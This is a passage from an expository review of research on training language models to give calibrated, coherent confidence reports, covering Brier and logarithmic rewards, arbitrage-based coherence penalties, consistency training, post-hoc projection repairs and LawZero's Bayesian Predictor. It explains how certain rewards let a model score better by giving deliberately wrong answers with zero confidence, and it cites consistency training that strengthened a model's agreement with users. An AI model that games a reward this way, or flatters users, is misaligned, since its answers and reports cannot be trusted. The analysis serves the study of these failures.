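A correct answer with confidence 0.9 scores 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at confidence 0.9, but only 0.01 at confidence 0.1.

Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward does not favour a deliberately wrong answer reported with a confidence of 0, even though the Brier term alone would score it perfectly. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The best confidence for any answer is therefore q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be correct and 0 for an answer that is sure to be wrong.

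Without the reward for correctness, a model can score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An answer with an even chance of being right, honestly reported as 50% likely, has an expected Brier loss of 0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer reported as 0% likely has a loss of zero. Damani and colleagues note that two earlier methods rewarded calibration alone and so have this weakness.

The logarithmic score can favour deliberately wrong answers even with the reward for correctness. The expected reward for an honest report becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.07 when p is 0.6. A deliberately wrong answer given zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better to answer wrongly whenever its best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. A larger reward for correctness lowers this threshold but never removes it, because for a small enough p the expected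 logarithmic loss exceeds any fixed multiple of p. Damani and colleagues' theorem therefore covers only bounded proper scores. The problem arises because the model chooses the answer, and therefore the event its confidence refers to, whereas in a forecasting tournament the organiser chooses the questions.

They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so it would often have good reason to be unsure. The table gives the results on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training. To compute the calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy.

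| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

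The Brier term removed most of the overconfidence on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The calibration error was still large on unfamiliar datasets. In a second experiment, on mathematics problems, the term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate confidence model did equally well.

Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the Brier term to skip the analysis, its error was only 0.09. The paper appeared at the peer-reviewed International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

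### Whether coherence followed

Each reward depends on a single answer and its confidence, so training does not directly reward coherence among the model's confidences in rival answers. To measure this coherence, Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to the same question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be correct, the sum should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA, the sums for the model trained with the Brier term clustered tightly around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, though by much less than the sums for the model trained only for correctness. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their model may still be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

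This comes close to the experiment missing from the comparisons of finished models, because both versions started from the same model and learned from the same questions. It supports the view that proper scoring reduces incoherence. But the correctness-only model was never trained to state its confidence, so the experiment compares scored reports with unscored ones and does not show that a proper score works better than an improper one.

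The test also covers only the rival answers that a model gives. As the reward pushes the model toward its most likely answer, it gives other answers less often, so training has fewer chances to correct its confidence in them. During training, the model also never has to report the probability that an answer is wrong, or that one of two answers is right. Its reports of those probabilities might be inconsistent with the ones that training does score.

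### Penalties that need no outcomes

Isaiah Andrews, who with Sarkar measured arbitrage profits in stock forecasts, has proposed using the same measure in training (*Revealed Rationality*, 2026). A program generates a situation with known logical relations, such as the possible combinations of rain in Boston, rain in New York and an hour of sunshine. It prompts the model for the probabilities of many events, computes the arbitrage profit, and uses it as a penalty. Computing the penalty doesn't require knowing the actual weather, so the supply of training questions is practically unlimited. The penalty is zero only for coherent reports, so answers that incur no penalty would pass any other test of coherence.

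Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, because the forecasts it gives when playing two different forecasters need not be consistent. He would describe each situation in several wordings and count differences between the model's answers as violations. A second model could search for the situations where the first is most incoherent. He also proposes similar penalties for choices, which are zero when the model's purchases at different prices, or its investments, are consistent with maximising a single utility function.

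The theorems behind these penalties are proven, and Andrews also proves results about how to compute the penalties for choices. He has only proposed the training method, in a working paper rather than a peer-reviewed article, and reports no training run. He also cites evidence for the rival approach. In 2025, Chandak and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced the arbitrage available on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the training did not target consistency.

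Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more general case. Ordinary training evaluates each answer separately, they argue, so it cannot detect faults that appear only when one compares answers. An example is a model that changes its answer to a factual question to suit the user's stated opinion. Each answer may look reasonable by itself. They propose a function that grades a group of related answers together, for instance 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not, and describe three ways to use it:

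- Treat consistency as a hard requirement, for example by discarding inconsistent answers when the model generates them.
- Add the function to an ordinary training objective, with a weight that sets its importance.
- Find the consistent distribution over answers closest to the model's current one, and train the model towards it.

The paper went through peer review for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, but it argues for a research programme and presents no experiments of its own. Damani, Puri and Jacob Andreas worked on both this paper and the Brier reward. Pres and colleagues count that reward as a kind of consistency training, in which a model's statements about its own accuracy must match its record. Unlike the other kinds, it requires known answers. A developer could therefore combine the two approaches.

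### Coherent reports that are empty or false

The main objection to a coherence term is that a model can satisfy it with reports that carry no information about the event. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8. We can compare four pairs of reports for the event and its negation.

| Reports | Arbitrage profit | Expected Brier loss, summed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
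| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1.60 |

Only the second pair receives a coherence penalty, although it is almost as accurate as the true probabilities. A model that answers 0.5 to every question and its negation receives no penalty, and neither does one that assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer and 0 to the right one.

More demanding coherence checks would catch a model that reports 0.5 for every event. If exactly one of three horses will win, its reports for the three horses sum to 1.5 instead of 1. But these checks would not catch a model that is certain of a single false story and answers every question as the story implies, because its reports are coherent on any list of events. Only a score based on what actually happened would penalise that model.

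Both failures occurred in an experiment in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026). The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer yes-or-no questions about known facts correctly. In some runs, the loss also included the arbitrage profit of an imaginary trader. The trader could profit when the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation didn't sum to 1, or when its probabilities for the same claim differed between a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. For reports x and y, the profit is |x + y − 1|/2 in the first case and |x − y|/2 in the second.

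The coherence penalty cut the median profit on claims and their negations from 0.331, for models trained on the facts alone, to 0.003. But it also lowered average accuracy on new facts from 86 to 79 per cent, and two of the four runs collapsed. The models in those runs became coherent either by reporting 0.5 for every claim or by giving extreme, mutually consistent reports that no longer tracked the truth.

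As a safeguard, Dragonevskiy added a Brier score on claims whose truth he knew and on their negations. He excluded claims about fictional objects because the honest answer for those is 0.5. He also saved the model at regular intervals during each run and kept the version that did best on separate test questions about facts and consistency. With these changes, eight of ten runs met his standard for stability, and average accuracy on new facts was 85 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the models trained without either addition. The complete objective now requires labels, because calculating the Brier score depends on knowing which claims are true.

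He then removed the coherence term and kept the Brier score, to find out which of the two was responsible for the improvement.

| Additions to the training on facts | Profit from a claim and its negation (median) | Profit from two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Brier score and coherence term | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Scoring outcomes removed more than half of the incoherence between claims and their negations but had no clear effect on disagreements between formats. This is the most direct evidence so far that a coherence term can do something that outcome scoring alone does not. But the training run was short, and with enough training and a flexible enough model, scoring both formats against the truth would also make them agree.

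The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs fell to 51 per cent accuracy on facts. A smaller weight on the coherence term, or a larger one on the Brier score, prevented the collapse in four further runs, but that is too few to be conclusive. The main result held for a second family of models, Phi-3.5. Dragonevskiy says that no outside expert has reviewed the work, and that he wrote success criteria before each experiment but kept them in his own files rather than with an independent registry.

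He also found that low arbitrage profits can be a misleading sign of coherence even before any such training. An untrained copy of the 7-billion-parameter model had a median profit close to zero within each format, partly because it was almost completely certain of nearly all its answers, including those about fictional objects.

### How much weight to give the coherence term

Andrews answers the objection by saying that a coherence term should accompany other training signals and never replace them, and Pres and colleagues give the same answer. If the other signal is a strictly proper score on all the events, it does not conflict with the coherence term at the optimum. In the example with a true probability of 0.8, reports of 0.8 and 0.2 have the lowest Brier loss and no coherence penalty, so they minimise any weighted sum of the two.

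Training for coherence may make a model less accurate if it cannot reach the true probabilities. For example, the model that ignores the word "not" learns to report 0.74 for both a question and its negation. Suppose it is instead trained to minimize its average excess Brier loss plus λ times the arbitrage profit. If it reports x for both questions, with x above 0.5, the profit is x − 0.5, so the best report becomes 0.74 − λ/2. With λ = 0.3, the model reports 0.59, and its average excess loss rises from 0.032 to 0.055. Once λ reaches 0.48, it reports 0.5 for every question. A larger λ therefore makes the reports more coherent by discarding learned information, which could produce the empty reports that Dragonevskiy observed.

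The same problem can arise partway through training a flexible model. Suppose the model currently reports 0.8 and 0.3 for an event and its negation. Moving to 0.5 and 0.5 would remove the coherence penalty of 0.05λ but add 0.17 to the expected Brier loss. The move therefore lowers the objective when λ is above 3.4, even though moving to 0.8 and 0.2 would lower it further. Pres and colleagues warn of such degenerate solutions, including models that avoid contradiction by being excessively cautious. Making a model's answers more uniform may also spread an existing flaw. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training strengthened a model's tendency to agree with users.

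### When repairing reports must lower the loss

A developer can correct incoherent reports after training instead of penalising incoherence during it. The projection inequality of Predd and colleagues guarantees that projecting the reports onto the coherent set lowers the total loss whatever the outcome. For example, replacing reports of 0.8 and 0.3 for an event and its complement with their projection, 0.75 and 0.25, lowers the summed Brier loss by 0.005 whether or not the event occurs. The guarantee holds if the projection uses the divergence associated with the score. The score must also be additive and strictly proper, and must cover every event whose report changes.

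Dragonevskiy proves that projecting the reports onto any closed convex set that contains all the possible outcomes also lowers the Brier loss in every outcome, if the original reports lie outside the set. A program could therefore correct only the reports for events and their negations, ignore more complicated relations, and still be sure of an improvement.

The guarantee fails if the score covers only some of the events. In the example, the report of 0.8 was already correct, and the repair moves it to 0.75. This raises the excess loss from 0 to 0.0025 if the score covers only the event, but would lower it from 0.01 to 0.0025 if the score covered only the negation. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a forecaster who uses artificially generated questions to adjust her answer to a real one, because nobody scores the artificial questions. Her adjustment helps only if the artificial questions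 brought in better information than her original answer contained.

Using a different distance can also undo the benefit. Arbitrage profit corresponds to the largest change to any single report, so sometimes more than one repair minimizes it. Suppose a forecaster reports 0.6 for heads, 0.6 for tails and 0.7 for rain in Lima. Correcting the coin reports requires a change of 0.1, so a program may also change the rain report by up to 0.1 without increasing the distance. If it lowers that report to 0.6 and it rains, the Brier loss on rain increases by 0.07, more than the 0.02 saved on the coin. The logarithmic projection can also raise the Brier loss, as it did for the rain forecast of 0.95 and 0.55.

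People often judge a repair by its accuracy, the share of correct answers, which is not a strictly proper score. Dragonevskiy applied a repair based on arbitrage profit to an untrained model's reports. Accuracy rose from 53 to 61 per cent for claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50 to 47 per cent for pairs of paraphrases. For a pair of reports, the repair that minimizes the largest change also minimizes the squared distance, so the summed Brier loss cannot have risen for any pair. Accuracy can still fall if an answer counts as correct whenever the report is on the correct side of one half. Suppose a claim is true and the model gives it 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in another. Replacing both reports with their average, 0.45, lowers the summed Brier loss from 0.65 to 0.605 but makes both answers wrong instead of one.

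Paleka and colleagues' forecaster showed no improvement in accuracy when they adjusted its reports to remove some of the arbitrage. This does not contradict the theorem, because either their procedure and evaluation did not meet its conditions or the improvement was too small to notice. A forecaster that is already nearly coherent should improve only slightly, since most of its excess loss has causes other than incoherence.

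The guarantee for repair also does not apply to a coherence penalty during training. Projection replaces 0.8 and 0.3 with the nearest coherent pair. But any coherent pair satisfies the penalty equally, including 0.75 and 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0 and 1, and the path of training determines which one the model approaches. Of Pres and colleagues' three methods, training towards the closest consistent distribution is the most like projection. The guarantee would apply to it only if its measure of closeness matched the score and the model could produce the projected reports.

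### Making the Bayesian posterior the target

LawZero, a research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, proposes a training objective that would make a separate coherence term unnecessary. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called the Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the distribution obtained by conditioning a prior over the truth of the statements on a dataset. Because a posterior is a probability distribution, a model that matched it exactly would be coherent. Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to have its only minimum at the posterior, but stating this requirement does not by itself produce a loss that satisfies it.

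The design also changes what the model learns from, to avoid a problem with next-token training that Dragonevskiy illustrates with a simple proof. Suppose half the writers in a corpus assert a claim and the other half deny it. The first group writes 70 per cent of its texts in a formal style, and the second group writes 30 per cent of its texts that way. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is informal. A trader can sell a ticket on the claim at 0.7, buy one at 0.3, and keep 0.40 whether or not the claim is true. More text does not help, because the model has already learned the correct frequencies. The incoherence comes from training on how often writers assert the claim, and scoring the reports against whether the claim is true would not reward it.

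Bengio and colleagues would convert most source texts into records of who said what. "Author A asserted the claim" and "Author B denied the claim" can both be true, so the dataset would no longer contain a contradiction. The claim itself would become a separate, unobserved statement whose probability the Predictor has to infer from all the evidence. A user who asks about the claim would then get that probability rather than an imitation of either author. The objective would also penalise inconsistent probabilities among the statements the model uses to explain its answer, so the model would be trained directly for coherence as well as on data.

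The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a model that would cause serious harm despite a safeguard on its outputs, under assumptions about the training process and the rarity of dangerous models. The argument that the Predictor would approach the posterior assumes enough computation. The paper is a preprint. It gives requirements for converting the source texts but no finished algorithm, and it relies on proofs and informal argument rather than results from a trained model.

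Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may be wrong if the prior is poor or the data are insufficient, so a perfect Predictor could be coherent but mistaken. A real Predictor would also stop short of the training objective's minimum. The location of the minimum is not enough to determine how incoherent the model could be just before reaching it, because that depends on how quickly the objective rises as the reports move away from the posterior. The projection inequality specifies how quickly it rises for an additive, strictly proper score on all the related events.
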